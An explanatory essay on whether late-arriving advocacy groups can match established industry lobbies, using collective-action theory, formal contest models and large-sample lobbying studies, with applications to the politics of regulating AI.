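# Can late-entering advocacy groups match established industry lobbying in regulatory contests?

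## What it means to enter late and to match an industry

Lobbying is an attempt by organised groups to influence legislators and officials, mostly by giving them information, arguments and help with drafting. In Washington, businesses and their trade associations make up the largest share of those who lobby. Groups that want an industry regulated usually form later, often after an accident or a scandal, when the industry's lobbyists are already at work. Whether these groups can catch up depends on what "late" and "catching up" mean, and each can mean several things.

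The National Association of Manufacturers, which represents American industrial firms, was a well-funded lobby for most of the twentieth century. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) reported that it had a few thousand members, that about 5 per cent of them supplied half the money, and that it had spent as much as 5.5 million dollars a year on politics. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, founded in 1967 and 1970, had no such members and lived at first on grants from a few foundations, including Ford and Carnegie (Melnick, 1998, *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*). But the manufacturers' spending brought them less influence than one might expect. Olson noted that their association had failed to stop measures it opposed, and that some observers thought its support was the "kiss of death" for a cause. A few committed environmental advocates,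 by contrast, had a large part in shaping the Clean Air Act.

The environmental groups were late entrants, meaning they began lobbying on an issue after their main opponents were already active and known to officials. An established lobby is an industry's firms and associations that have staff, contacts and a record of influence in the policy area. Its head start is the influence it already has when the present contest begins, without further spending.

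### Late for what, and equal in what

An old organisation can come late to a single issue. The Sierra Club and the National Audubon Society had existed for decades as conservation and recreation societies when, on Melnick's account, they stepped up their political work and gave environmentalism a large middle-class membership. They had to learn the issue, but they already had members and were already known. A young organisation entering an old policy field has to learn the issue, find members and explain who it is, all at once. A group of any age can also join a single decision late, for instance by first writing to an agency after the draft rule is published, so a group founded last year may be involved earlier than a century-old trade association.

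The remedies differ too. An old society can hire the expertise it lacks, while a young one needs years to develop or a generous donor. A group that missed the early stage of a decision may have to wait for the next one, even if it has ample expertise and resources.

Groups that enter late also tend to have little money and to face opponents with a head start. When such a group loses, the cause may be its delay, its lack of money, its opponent's standing, or some combination. A clean test would compare groups that have equal resources and equally placed opponents but enter at different times. Researchers can rarely run that test, but formal models of contests can treat the head start and spending as separate quantities.

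"Matching" an industry is just as loose a term. It can mean spending as much, getting as much access (meetings, returned calls, seats on advisory committees), or getting outcomes as good. Spending is the easiest to count, but the manufacturers' association shows how little it can guarantee. Access is closer to what matters, though an official who gives each side an hour may have decided beforehand. A late entrant's real goal is equal outcomes, but these are hard to define when one side wants a new law and the other is happy with the status quo, which stays in force if nobody acts.

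### Why the industry is usually there first

The standard explanation comes from the economist Olson. He argued that a shared interest does not by itself give anyone a reason to pay for defending it, because each member of the group benefits whether or not he paid. A member's incentive to pay depends on his share of the total gain.

Suppose that a proposed safety rule would cost an industry of ten equal firms 100 million dollars and save 100 million people 1.50 dollars each, or 150 million in total. A lobbying campaign against the rule costs 5 million. Each firm stands to lose 10 million, so any one of them would pay for the campaign alone if it raised the chance of defeating the rule by more than 50 percentage points. If the ten firms split the bill, each pays half a million, and the campaign is worth paying for if it raises that chance by more than 5 points. On the other side, each person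 has only 1.50 dollars at stake, too little to affect the result, so the larger total interest goes undefended. These figures are invented, but Olson (2008) makes a similar comparison in *collective action*, a dictionary entry on his own theory. A member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, and a millionth in a group of a million.

Trade associations fit Olson's theory well. Of 421 in the American metal products industry, in a count he cited, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Many also sell their members things that outsiders cannot get, such as trade statistics, credit references and technical advice. Olson called these private rewards and penalties selective incentives, and he thought that large groups could not organise without them. In the dictionary entry, he added that groups that do manage to organise usually take a long time, and that established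 groups have easier access to selective incentives than would-be entrants do. If he was right, groups representing the public arrive late and poorly funded for the same reason, which makes the two handicaps hard to separate in any data.

Olson acknowledged limits to his argument. He thought single industries have disproportionate power over questions of special importance to them, but business as a whole does not, because it is a large and scattered group. Particular industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, while the business community as a whole failed to stop the trend towards progressive taxation and social-welfare legislation. He also considered the theory not particularly useful for philanthropic and religious organisations. Oliver, in *Paradox of group size*, objects that a large population contains more resources and more potential contributors, and a campaign needs only enough of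 them to get started. American women and African Americans have produced far larger movements than small constituencies have.

The environmental groups are the hardest case to reconcile with Olson's theory. They relied first on foundation grants, then on legal fees collected under environmental statutes, and later on small donors who gave for the sake of the cause (which political scientists call a purposive incentive). The early patrons did for these groups roughly what ten firms do for an industry. They were few, each could pay for a lot, and each could see what the money did, although their stake was not financial.

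Public-interest groups remained a small share of Washington lobbies even as their number grew. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, tallies the organisations in a directory of Washington representatives. Between 1981 and 2006, the directory gained 313 public-interest groups, which more than doubled their number, and 1,898 corporations, an increase of 62 per cent. By 2006, corporations, trade associations and professional associations made up about 52 per cent of the list and public-interest groups 4 per cent.

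The political scientist James Q. Wilson qualified the theory in another way, by asking who bears the burden of a policy as well as who gains from it. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book on regulatory agencies, sets out the four combinations.

| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Nearly everyone | Client politics | The beneficiaries lobby almost unopposed, as with a tax loophole |
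| A few | Another few | Interest-group politics | Two organised sides fight |
| Nearly everyone | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | The payers are organised, and somebody has to rouse the rest |
| Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Majoritarian politics | Neither side has much organisation |

Most late entrants who seek regulation are in the third row. Olson's arithmetic suggests that they should lose, yet such laws do pass. Wilson's entrepreneur is a politician, journalist or advocate who gets an inattentive public to pay attention, or credibly threatens to. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, never organised large numbers of consumers. In an account that Melnick takes from the political scientist Douglas Arnold, Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer, and the press and rival candidates publicised the labels. A scandal can have much the same effect. Culpepper,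 Jung and Lee (2023) give the example of the Sarbanes–Oxley law on corporate governance, which passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, although the House majority had opposed it weeks before.

Critics have found three weaknesses in the grid. DeLong reports the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will fall. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* drops costs and benefits altogether and sorts issues by which sides are organised, arguing that politics itself determines who bears the costs. Paul Quirk, once Wilson's research assistant, complains in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) that the grid ignores ideology. He thinks nothing matters more in a polarised legislature than whether an issue sets liberals against conservatives or divides both camps. For AI, Schuck's objection seems the most serious,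 because much of the dispute is about how large the harms are.

### Where an outsider can get in

A regulation in the United States starts at the agenda stage, when officials come to see a problem as one they should act on. No procedure governs this stage. An outsider enters by raising the issue's salience, which is the attention that the public, press and politicians give it. This is easy in the month after a disaster and very hard at other times.

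The next stage is the statute. Legislators draft a bill, committees amend it, both chambers vote and the president signs. Outsiders can find a sponsor, testify or supply text. A bill can die at any of these steps, so the side that prefers the status quo has the easier task. But the slow process gives latecomers more than one try. Congress considered amendments to the Clean Air Act in nearly every session of the 1980s and passed them only in 1990, so a group formed in 1985 still had time to lobby before the final vote.

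Statutes leave much of the detail to agencies. In the pre-proposal stage, before an agency publishes a draft rule, contacts are mostly informal, and people the staff already know have the advantage. In the next stage, notice and comment, the agency publishes its proposal, takes written comments from anyone, including newcomers, and issues a final rule. But by then the staff have usually spent months or years on the draft, and a commenter is asking them to undo their own work.

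After the final rule, firms or advocates that lost can go to court if they can show that the rule harms them. Several environmental statutes also let citizens sue to enforce the law. Groups that enter at this late stage can still influence the earlier stage of legislation, as the Sierra Club did. It won a case over air quality in places where the air was still clean, and several years later, in 1977, Congress wrote a programme on that subject into the Clean Air Act. Melnick thinks it highly unlikely that Congress would ever have considered the programme without the court victory.

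The last stage is revision, which has no end date. Congress may amend the statute, a new administration may rewrite the rule, or enforcement may slacken. Writing in 1955, Marver Bernstein expected enforcement to slacken normally, because the public loses interest and the agency, left alone with the firms it regulates, comes to value good relations with them. The reformers of the 1960s and 1970s had read this literature and put deadlines, citizen suits and rights of participation into the new environmental laws to prevent this. Melnick judges that they largely succeeded. A late entrant therefore has reason to care as much about procedural clauses as about the standard itself, since those clauses determine whether it can return to the contest later.

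### Success, influence and the issues that never come up

A group has lobbying success when the outcome is close to what it wanted, and influence to the extent that its own activity changed the outcome. American makers of CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, endorsed the treaty restricting them once they saw a profit in it. They ended up on the winning side, but, as Melnick points out, benefiting from a regulation does not show that they brought it about. Measuring a group's influence requires knowing what would have happened without it. Dür (2008), in *Measuring interest group influence*, cites a 1955 complaint that influence lacks even an obvious unit of measurement, and finds little to add. Mahoney (2007), in *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union*, says that scholars had avoided the subject for this reason, and she measures success instead.

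Which side succeeded in a lobbying contest can depend on how success is measured. Suppose regulation is scored from 0, no regulation, to 100, strict licensing. The law stands at 0, the industry wants it to stay there, a late entrant wants 100, and the legislature settles on 30. Measured by distance from the outcome, the industry did better, because it missed its goal by 30 points and the late entrant missed by 70. Measured by movement from the status quo, the late entrant did better, because the law moved 30 points toward its goal. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) compares both kinds of measure using simulations and European data, and finds that judgments of who succeeded differ depending on whether the measure accounts for what would happen if no agreement were reached. A finding that "business wins" or "citizen groups win" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which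 kind of measure the study used.

Neither measure helps with an issue that an established lobby has kept off the agenda. Such an issue has no bill to vote on, no draft rule to comment on, and often no lobbying report that names it. Researchers who sample live disputes miss these cases, so they probably understate the advantage of being there first. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Agenda-setting came up in 15 of them as a way the industry influences policy, more often than any other. Researchers also miss some of the influence of advocacy groups, a smaller error in the opposite direction, because legislators leave no record when they avoid a vote for fear of criticism. They had reason to do this once Nader had shown several times that he could rouse the public.

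People often describe all of this as regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define that as regulation, whether in the law as written or as applied, that the regulated industry consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own, by its own intent and action. According to The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they proposed this definition because most charges of capture lack a well-specified causal claim. The standard is demanding enough that winning one vote does not meet it, and neither does persuading officials of something true. Carpenter admits in ProMarket that the public interest is hard to define, and suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed, but this helps little on issues where Congress has passed none. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024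 did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many disliked how much influence the industry had.

### Who is late in AI

AI only partly fits the usual pattern of a new challenger facing an old industry. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group (an advocacy organisation that seeks rules to reduce severe risks from advanced AI), dates from 2014, before OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021). But Google, Microsoft and Meta had dealt with Congress and regulators for years over privacy and competition before general-purpose AI became a political issue.

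Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent from 2022 to 2023, with industry employing 85 per cent of the 2023 total. More than half of the 2023 lobbyists had therefore not been working on AI the year before. Industry outnumbered everyone else, but much of its lobbying force was new to the subject. The count does not include how many of these new lobbyists already knew the relevant officials from other work, and those contacts matter more for a head start than the year they first reported lobbying on AI.

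## Formal models of contests in which one side starts ahead

Economists often model lobbying as a contest in which rivals compete for a prize by spending effort they cannot recover. Such models leave out most of politics, but a modeller can change the order of moves or the size of a head start while holding everything else fixed.

In the standard model, developed by the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If an industry spends x and advocates spend y, the advocates win with probability y/(x + y). Suppose winning is worth 100 to the industry and 25 to the advocates, in the same units as effort. The 25 represents what the advocates could raise for the fight, which may be far less than the rule is worth to the public because, as Olson argued, scattered beneficiaries rarely pay for their own defence.

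Suppose first that the industry chooses effort x and the advocates choose effort y, each without seeing the other's choice. The industry's expected payoff is 100x/(x + y) − x. One more unit of effort raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so it keeps spending until 100y/(x + y)² = 1. The advocates keep spending until 25x/(x + y)² = 1. Setting the left-hand sides equal gives x = 4y. Substituting this into the industry's condition gives 100y/(25y²) = 1, so y = 4 and x = 16. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) gives more general versions of the two spending conditions.

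The advocates therefore win 20 per cent of the time. Their net payoff is 0.2 × 25 − 4 = 1, and the industry's is 0.8 × 100 − 16 = 64. These spending choices form a Nash equilibrium, because neither side could do better by changing only its own spending. The advocates do badly because they hold only a fifth of the combined stakes; in this example, neither side enters late or has a head start.

### Committing first

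If the industry instead spends first, publicly and irreversibly, the advocates see x and choose the y that satisfies their own condition, (x + y)² = 25x. This gives y = 5√x − x, which falls to zero at x = 25. Up to that point, the industry's chance of winning is √x/5 and its payoff is 20√x − x, which is still rising at x = 25. Spending more than 25 would gain the industry nothing, because it is already certain to win. It therefore spends exactly 25, the advocates stay out, and the industry nets 75 instead of 64. Moving second reduces the advocates' chance of winning from 20 per cent to zero.

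If the advocates commit first, the industry's best reply satisfies (x + y)² = 100y, so it spends x = 10√y − y. The advocates then win with probability √y/10, and their payoff, 2.5√y − y, is highest when √y = 1.25. They therefore spend about 1.56, the industry spends about 10.94, and the advocates win 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Who commits first | Industry spends | Advocates spend | Advocates' chance | Industry's net payoff | Advocates' net payoff |
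|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 4 | 20% | 64 | 1 |
| Industry | 25 | 0 | 0% | 75 | 0 |
| Advocates | 10.94 | 1.56 | 12.5% | 76.56 | 1.56 |

The advocates come out ahead by spending less, even though they win less often, because the industry then spends less too. The industry responds to an effort of 1 with 9, an effort of 4 with 16, and an effort of 9 with 21. Up to an effort of about 6, each extra unit from the advocates leads the industry to add more than one, so cutting back from 4 to 1.56 lowers the industry's spending by more than the advocates' own.

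Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found the same pattern for unevenly matched rivals in general. A favourite that can commit first spends more than it would if both sides moved at once, and an underdog that can commit first spends less. Baik and Shogren (2008), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, a reprint of their 1992 comment on Dixit, define the favourite as the side whose chance of winning exceeds one half at the Nash equilibrium. They point out that the favourite's extra spending makes the whole contest more wasteful. In the example, total effort is 25 when the industry leads, 12.5 when the advocates lead, and 20 when they move together.

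Dixit took the order of moves as given, but Baik and Shogren, and independently the economist Wolfgang Leininger, let the two sides choose when to move. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, summarise the result that the underdog always moves before the favourite and that no other order would make either side better off. This is consistent with the table, where the industry nets slightly more by waiting than by moving first. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994), a comment on Leininger's work, restates his finding that total spending is also lower than when both sides move at once.

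An advocacy group is "better off" entering first in the sense that its payoff is 1.56, a figure that values money saved as highly as policy won. A group whose donors gave for this one cause would probably prefer a 20 per cent chance of winning to a 12.5 per cent chance. It can still get the 20 per cent chance after entering first, by committing 4 and accepting the industry's reply of 16. Early entry thus gives the advocates an extra option and takes nothing away. The option's value depends on whether they have another use for the money.

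*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects partly followed these predictions. Favourites who moved first spent more than predicted for simultaneous moves, and underdogs often chose the best available reply. Total spending was significantly above the Nash level.

In Morgan and Várdy's model, the advantage of committing first disappears if the side moving later must pay even a small amount to find out what its rival has spent. Suppose the advocates in the example expect the industry to spend 25, so they stay out without checking. The industry could then win with a token sum, so it would not spend 25, and the advocates' expectation would be wrong. The only amounts both sides can correctly expect are 16 and 4, the same as when they move at once. Morgan and Várdy think many regulatory and legislative fights are like this. Anyone can find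 out that a pressure group has hired a Washington lobbying firm, and roughly for how much, but nobody learns how well the firm did until the agency rules or Congress votes.

They contrast this with the long jump, where the second jumper sees how far the first one went. When a rival can observe results instead of effort, and the cost of observing them is low enough, committing first keeps its full value. In lobbying, a published draft rule or a public list of committed votes similarly shows a late entrant how far the industry has got, which may lead the entrant to give up.

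A second objection applies to the prediction that the underdog moves first and the favourite second. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi let effort reduce the value of the prize, as when two sides fight so long over a law that it is worth less to both of them. The sides may then prefer to move at the same time, and in some cases the favourite leads. The prediction that established lobbies will wait for the challenger is therefore weak, because it depends on the fighting not reducing the value of the prize.

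### A head start

An industry that commits first still has to exert effort in the current contest, whereas a head start, such as officials' trust or a record of useful advice, requires no further effort. The simplest way to model a head start is to add a fixed amount h to the industry's effort x, so that advocates who exert effort y win with probability y/(h + x + y).

The industry's total is X = h + x, its head start plus its spending. Its condition for further spending is 100y/(X + y)² = 1, which is the old condition with X in place of x, and the advocates' condition changes in the same way. The solution is again X = 16 and y = 4. An industry with a head start of 10 therefore spends 6, and one with a head start of 16 spends nothing. In both cases the advocates spend 4 and win 20 per cent of the time.

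When h is above 16, the industry already has more influence than it would choose to buy, so it spends nothing. The advocates then respond only to h, spending y = 5√h − h and winning with probability 1 − √h/5. At h = 20, they spend about 2.4 and win about 11 per cent of the time. When h is 25 or more, they stay out.

| Head start | Industry's new spending | Advocates spend | Advocates' chance | Industry's net payoff |
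|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 20% | 64 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 20% | 74 |
| 16 | 0 | 4 | 20% | 80 |
| 20 | 0 | 2.4 | 11% | 89 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

So a moderate head start saves the industry money without hurting the advocates on this issue, though the industry can use the savings elsewhere. A large head start shuts the advocates out as completely as the industry's first move did, and this effect does not depend on their seeing it. Advocates who did not know about a head start of 25 and spent 4 anyway would win 4/29 of the time, about 14 per cent, and lose money on average.

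The table also shows how spending records can mislead researchers who study lobbying. The industry wins most often when it spends least, so a researcher who compared these five cases would find that higher industry spending is correlated with industry defeat. The cause of this pattern is influence that the records omit.

Faced with a head start of 20, the advocates can try to eliminate it, perhaps by discrediting the industry's experts or getting the issue moved to officials who owe the industry nothing. If they succeed completely, their chance of winning rises from 11 to 20 per cent. Or they can raise more money and support. Suppose they double the value of winning to 50. The two conditions now give X = 2y, so y = 11.1 and X = 22.2. A head start of 20 is below 22.2, so it again only saves the industry money, and the advocates win a third of the time. In this example, a larger campaign helps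 them more than eliminating the whole head start, because whether 20 counts as a large head start depends on the stakes.

Adding h to effort treats influence as a stock of past lobbying. *Access to Proposers and Influence in Collective Policymaking* (Judd, 2022) models an interest group with access to a politician who can make proposals. This access alone shifts policy, even if the group never lobbies. Other politicians expect that politician's future proposals to favour the group, and they adjust what they themselves will propose and accept. The adjustment can help or hurt the group, and the harm may exceed what the group gains from its access. A head start that depends partly on others' expectations can therefore be a disadvantage overall.

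### Moving last

Tullock's contest resembles a decision by a single official. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models a legislative vote instead and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. In the model, two lobbies take turns offering legislators money, or other help that uses up the lobbies' resources, in exchange for votes. The losing lobby always gets a last chance to attack the winner's majority.

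In a simple example, nine legislators vote on a bill they do not care about. One lobby wants it passed and must make its offers first. Its opponent would then pay up to W to stop it. If the first lobby buys a bare majority of five, the opponent needs to win back only one of them, so each of the five must receive W, for a total of 5W. If it buys six, the opponent must win back two, so W/2 each is enough, for a total of 3W. Buying seven legislators costs 2.33W, eight costs 2W, and all nine costs 1.8W, because the opponent must then win back five people who have W/5 each. Buying all nine is therefore the cheapest way to secure a safe majority, but it still costs the first lobby 1.8 times the most its opponent would pay.

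The side that moves last usually pays nothing. Its opponent makes offers only if it can afford 1.8W, which is enough to make an attack hopeless. Otherwise, the bill fails. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, later worked out exactly when a lobby should buy every legislator and when it should buy only a bare majority, correcting one of the original conditions.

An advocacy group that enters late does not necessarily gain the advantage of moving last. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, recall Groseclose and Snyder's reason for the order of moves. Any bill has to beat the status quo, so those who want change must assemble their majority first, and those defending the existing law can wait and then respond. In a fight over new regulation, the defender is normally the industry, so even an advocacy group that starts lobbying after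 the industry would usually have to make the first offer.

With the stakes used so far, advocates would have to be willing to pay 180 to beat an industry that would pay 100 to prevent a new law. When the industry instead wants to change the law, for example by repealing a rule already in force, advocates willing to pay 56 can hold off an industry willing to pay 100, since 1.8 × 56 is just over 100. The gap between 180 and 56 comes entirely from which side is defending the existing law, and it widens where a minority can block a bill. In the US Senate, 41 of 100 members can stop most legislation by refusing to end debate, so the same arithmetic gives a ratio of 100/41, or about 2.4, instead of 1.8.

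In this model, a head start means that legislators already favor one side. One of Fehrler and Schneider's settings has seven legislators and an opponent of change who is willing to pay 60. If the legislators are almost indifferent, a majority for change costs 109. If each legislator needs about 20 to overcome a preference for the status quo, that majority costs 238.

Fehrler and Schneider tested the model on 162 students in Zurich, with a computer playing the legislators. When legislators were nearly indifferent, the side seeking change won 66 per cent of the time if it moved first and 90 per cent if both sides moved at once. With reluctant legislators, the figures were 49 and 78 per cent. In theory, it should have won every time it moved first in both settings. Fehrler and Schneider attribute much of the shortfall to mistakes by the side seeking change, so part of the last mover's advantage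 in the laboratory came from having an easier problem to solve. Some defenders of the status quo also paid more for victory than it was worth to them.

The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, whom Fehrler and Schneider quote, reject the fixed order of offers because they see nothing to stop an opponent from approaching legislators at the same time as its rival. Simultaneous offers make change considerably cheaper in a version of the model with three nearly indifferent legislators and an opponent willing to pay 2. The side seeking change must spend 5 if it moves first, but if both sides move together, it spends 2.25 on average and wins at least 96 per cent of the time.

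The bill has so far been fixed, but in practice somebody drafts it with the expected lobbying in mind. Suppose the full version of a bill is worth 25 to the advocates and costs the industry 100. With nine indifferent legislators, the advocates cannot afford to pass it. A weaker version, perhaps one that requires only disclosure, is worth 20 to the advocates and costs the industry 10. The advocates need 18 to secure this version, less than it is worth to them, so it passes even though the industry moves last. Schneider (2014) finds that strategic choice of the proposal may even turn the advantage of moving second into a disadvantage. Schneider's earlier working paper, *The Larger the Better?*, reports that when one lobby grows, a sympathetic proposer may move the bill towards the other lobby. Late entrants who find a sponsor willing to draft strategically may therefore have much better odds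 than the ratio of 1.8 suggests, though a sponsor's sympathy does not guarantee a better outcome.

### When the head start grows while others learn

All of these models assume that the head start is fixed and that both sides know what they are fighting over. Neither assumption holds for a new technology. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn which rules would be right, and an industry that gains political power in the meantime.

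Callander argues that policymakers should simply regulate a settled technology before the industry becomes strong. With AI, though, nobody yet knows the right rules, and people learn about its harms mostly by using it. More use speeds up learning, but it also makes the industry larger and harder to regulate. By the time a policymaker knows which rules are right, the industry may be too strong for her to impose them. Earlier work on regulating new technology, including an article by Joshua Gans that Callander builds on, focused on whether learning comes before the harm, while Callander asks whether it comes before the loss of political control.

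In this example, the advocates can raise 25 today, while the harm is in doubt, and could raise 50 once it is proven. If they fight now, before the industry has any head start, they win 20 per cent of the time. If they wait for proof and the head start is still below 22, they win a third of the time. Above 22, their chance is 1 − √(h/50), where h is the head start, which falls back to 20 per cent at a head start of 32 and to zero at 50. Waiting for proof therefore gives them a better chance if the industry's head start is below 32 when the proof arrives. But nobody knows in advance how fast the head start or the evidence of harm will grow.

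Callander's argument, which he makes in words rather than with a solved model, depends on how market success turns into political power. He lists four sources of that power: the number of votes a firm or industry can reach through its workers and suppliers, how sympathetic the public finds its message, its money, and whether its supporters live where votes count most under the electoral rules. Only money follows more or less automatically from high valuations (the crypto industry used its money in the 2024 election). A very valuable AI company may still have few employees, concentrated in a few districts, and an unpopular message. Advocates who cannot match an industry's money can therefore still compete on message and numbers.

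In Callander's account, the firms that lead the market also lead in politics, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Later firms then have reason to copy that approach so that the standards don't shut them out. The leaders' political head start may therefore determine which kind of AI gets built. If so, a late-entering safety group would face an industry with one technical approach and one position to defend.

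Callander's first remedy is to separate market power from political power by giving authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry can shape the choice. He wonders how finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s rather than after. Groseclose and Snyder's arithmetic supports his argument. Once the agency exists, an industry that wants to abolish it is the side seeking change and needs 60 votes in the Senate, while the agency's defenders need 41. Callander concedes that the industry may capture the agency, so he thinks it matters a great deal which agency gets the job and who staffs it.

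Callander's other remedy is to shape the industry so that the same firms do not hold all the ingredients of power. Rules might keep the companies with the most money separate from those that employ many people and have an appealing message. He also hopes policymakers would learn more from a politically divided industry, because rival firms would reveal what they know when lobbying against one another. That hope is in some tension with his paper with Hongyi Li, which he cites for the finding that more market competition makes it harder for a policymaker to get firms to disclose what they know about harms. Political rivalry may work differently from market rivalry, but Callander does not show that it does.

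### Helping allies, answering opponents, changing the setting

In all these contests, the two sides try to influence the same officials. But much real lobbying goes to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, which would be a waste if the aim were to change their minds. In 2006, the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff explained this lobbying as a subsidy. A legislator cares about more causes than her staff can handle. A lobbyist who shares one of them gives her research, draft text and information about other members' positions, so she can do more for that cause without changing her views.

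Suppose an official divides 100 staff hours equally between two causes. A group then does work on one of them that would have taken her staff 40 hours. She now has 140 hours' worth of work, and if she still wants an equal split, each cause gets 70. The group's cause gains 20 hours, half of what the group contributed, because she moves 20 of her own staff hours to the other cause.

On this account, a late entrant needs at least one legislator who agrees with it and is short of expertise, but it does not need to outbid the industry for anyone. Without such an ally, a subsidy achieves nothing, though these legislators should be fairly common when the subject is new and technical. The industry's head start matters less with them because they were never going to work for the industry, but it matters again when the ally needs votes from colleagues whom the industry has been helping for years.

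David Austen-Smith and John Wright gave a different explanation in 1994, which they called counteractive lobbying. A group lobbies a friendly legislator mainly to keep her from changing her position after the other side has lobbied her. If no opponent is lobbying her, the group can save its effort. An established lobby may therefore look idle until a challenger appears, and then become very active. Similarly, in the Tullock example, an industry with a head start of 9 makes no effort until the advocates' effort passes 1, and it then adds more than they do, at least at first. Late entrants should expect counter-mobilisation as soon as they begin to matter, and early successes against an inactive opponent are weak evidence of how they will do later.

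Neither explanation accounts for cases in which an industry's influence collapses within a few years. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described American policy as long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. In the stable periods, a small circle of officials, committees and firms controls an issue. A favourable public image of the activity and a decision-making venue run by the circle's members protect that control. American nuclear power had both in the 1950s, when most people associated it with progress, and a single specialised agency and congressional committee oversaw it.

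When critics damage the image, other committees, courts and state governments take notice, and each may claim part of the issue. Every new venue brings in people with no ties to the industry, who publicize the criticism further. The feedback that used to protect the industry now works against it. In the example, h was tied to particular officials in a particular setting, so the industry loses most of it when the decision moves elsewhere.

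The change of setting can help either side. Baumgartner and Jones also described waves of enthusiasm, in which politicians build new institutions to promote an industry and then leave it alone. Many protected circles begin this way. Firms can look for a friendlier venue just as activists can, which is one reason Callander wants the legislature to assign authority over AI in advance. The theory gives late entrants a reason to have allies and draft text ready for a burst of change, but it doesn't predict when one will come, so they can't tell from it how long they will have to pay to stay ready.

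### What decides whether lateness hurts

The reassuring result about moderate head starts depends heavily on Tullock's lottery, in which even a small effort has some chance of winning. Many economists assume instead that the side with the greater total effort always wins and that neither side can recover its effort. In such a contest, a rival could narrowly exceed any fixed level of effort, so each side must make its own effort unpredictable.

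With stakes of 100 and 25 and no head start, the advocates in the all-or-nothing contest enter a quarter of the time. When they enter, they are equally likely to spend any amount up to 25, and they win half the time, for an overall chance of 12.5 per cent. With a head start of 20 against them, they enter only 5 per cent of the time and spend between 20 and 25. They win nine in ten of the contests they enter, for an overall chance of 4.5 per cent. Every unit of head start lowers their chance in this contest, so a head start of 10, which did them no harm in the lottery, reduces it from 12.5 to 10.5 per cent. An official weighing many considerations is probably closer to the lottery, and a roll-call vote on a single bill is probably closer to the all-or-nothing contest. If so, a latecomer has better prospects in settling the details of a rule than in a single vote on whether to have one.

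The order of moves matters less than the head start, for reasons that depend on the setting. In a contest for an official's judgment, moving second hurts only if the opponent's commitment is visible and irreversible. In a legislature, the important question is which side defends the status quo, which does not depend on when a group was founded. Late-arriving advocates who are defending an existing law are in a better position than an old organisation asking for a new one, provided their opponents cannot redraft the bill to divide them.

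A group deciding when to act most needs to know whether the head start is growing or shrinking. It shrinks as officials retire, committees change hands and firms lose interest. A head start of 40 that loses a quarter of its value each year falls below 25 after two years, when the advocates in the lottery have some chance again, and below 16 after four, when it no longer harms them. In that case, they can wait and build up their resources. If the industry is growing as Callander expects, waiting four years makes the head start harder to overcome, and a weak campaign now may do better than a strong one later.

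## Studies of large samples of disputes in Washington

In the formal models, defending the status quo gives a lobby a bigger advantage than arriving first, and an established lobby may win most often when it spends least. Testing these claims requires a sample of real disputes, including the many that never come to a vote or appear in a newspaper. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) assembled such a sample for *Lobbying and Policy Change*.

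### Ninety-eight issues over four years

Organisations that lobby the US federal government must regularly report what they lobby on and how much they spend. The researchers drew organisations at random from these reports, giving more weight to those that reported more activity. They then asked a staff lobbyist at each organisation to name the most recent federal issue he or she had dealt with. A company working on a hundred issues was more likely to enter the sample than a small charity, but each of its issues had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being named. Between 1999 and 2002 this produced 98 issues, from permanent trade relations with China to Medicare payments for clinical social workers in nursing homes.

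The lobbyists also named the other main players, and the team interviewed 315 people in all. It identified 2,221 advocates and grouped them into 214 sides. A side is everyone who wants the same outcome on an issue, whether or not they work together. About 40 per cent of the advocates were legislators or officials. Around 130 sides wanted a change in policy and a little over 80 defended the status quo. The most common pattern, found on 55 issues, was one side seeking change and one side opposing it. On 25 issues nobody defended existing policy, usually because the proposal had so little momentum that its natural opponents didn't bother to fight it.

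The team then followed every issue for about four years, or two Congresses, and recorded what had happened.

| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

The status quo survived on about seven issues in ten after two years and six in ten after four. When policy did change, the change was usually large. New limits on sulphur in petrol, for example, cut the permitted amount by 90 per cent. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this pattern to the scarcity of attention in Washington. Legislators ignore most proposals, and once persuaded to take one up, they see little point in making small changes.

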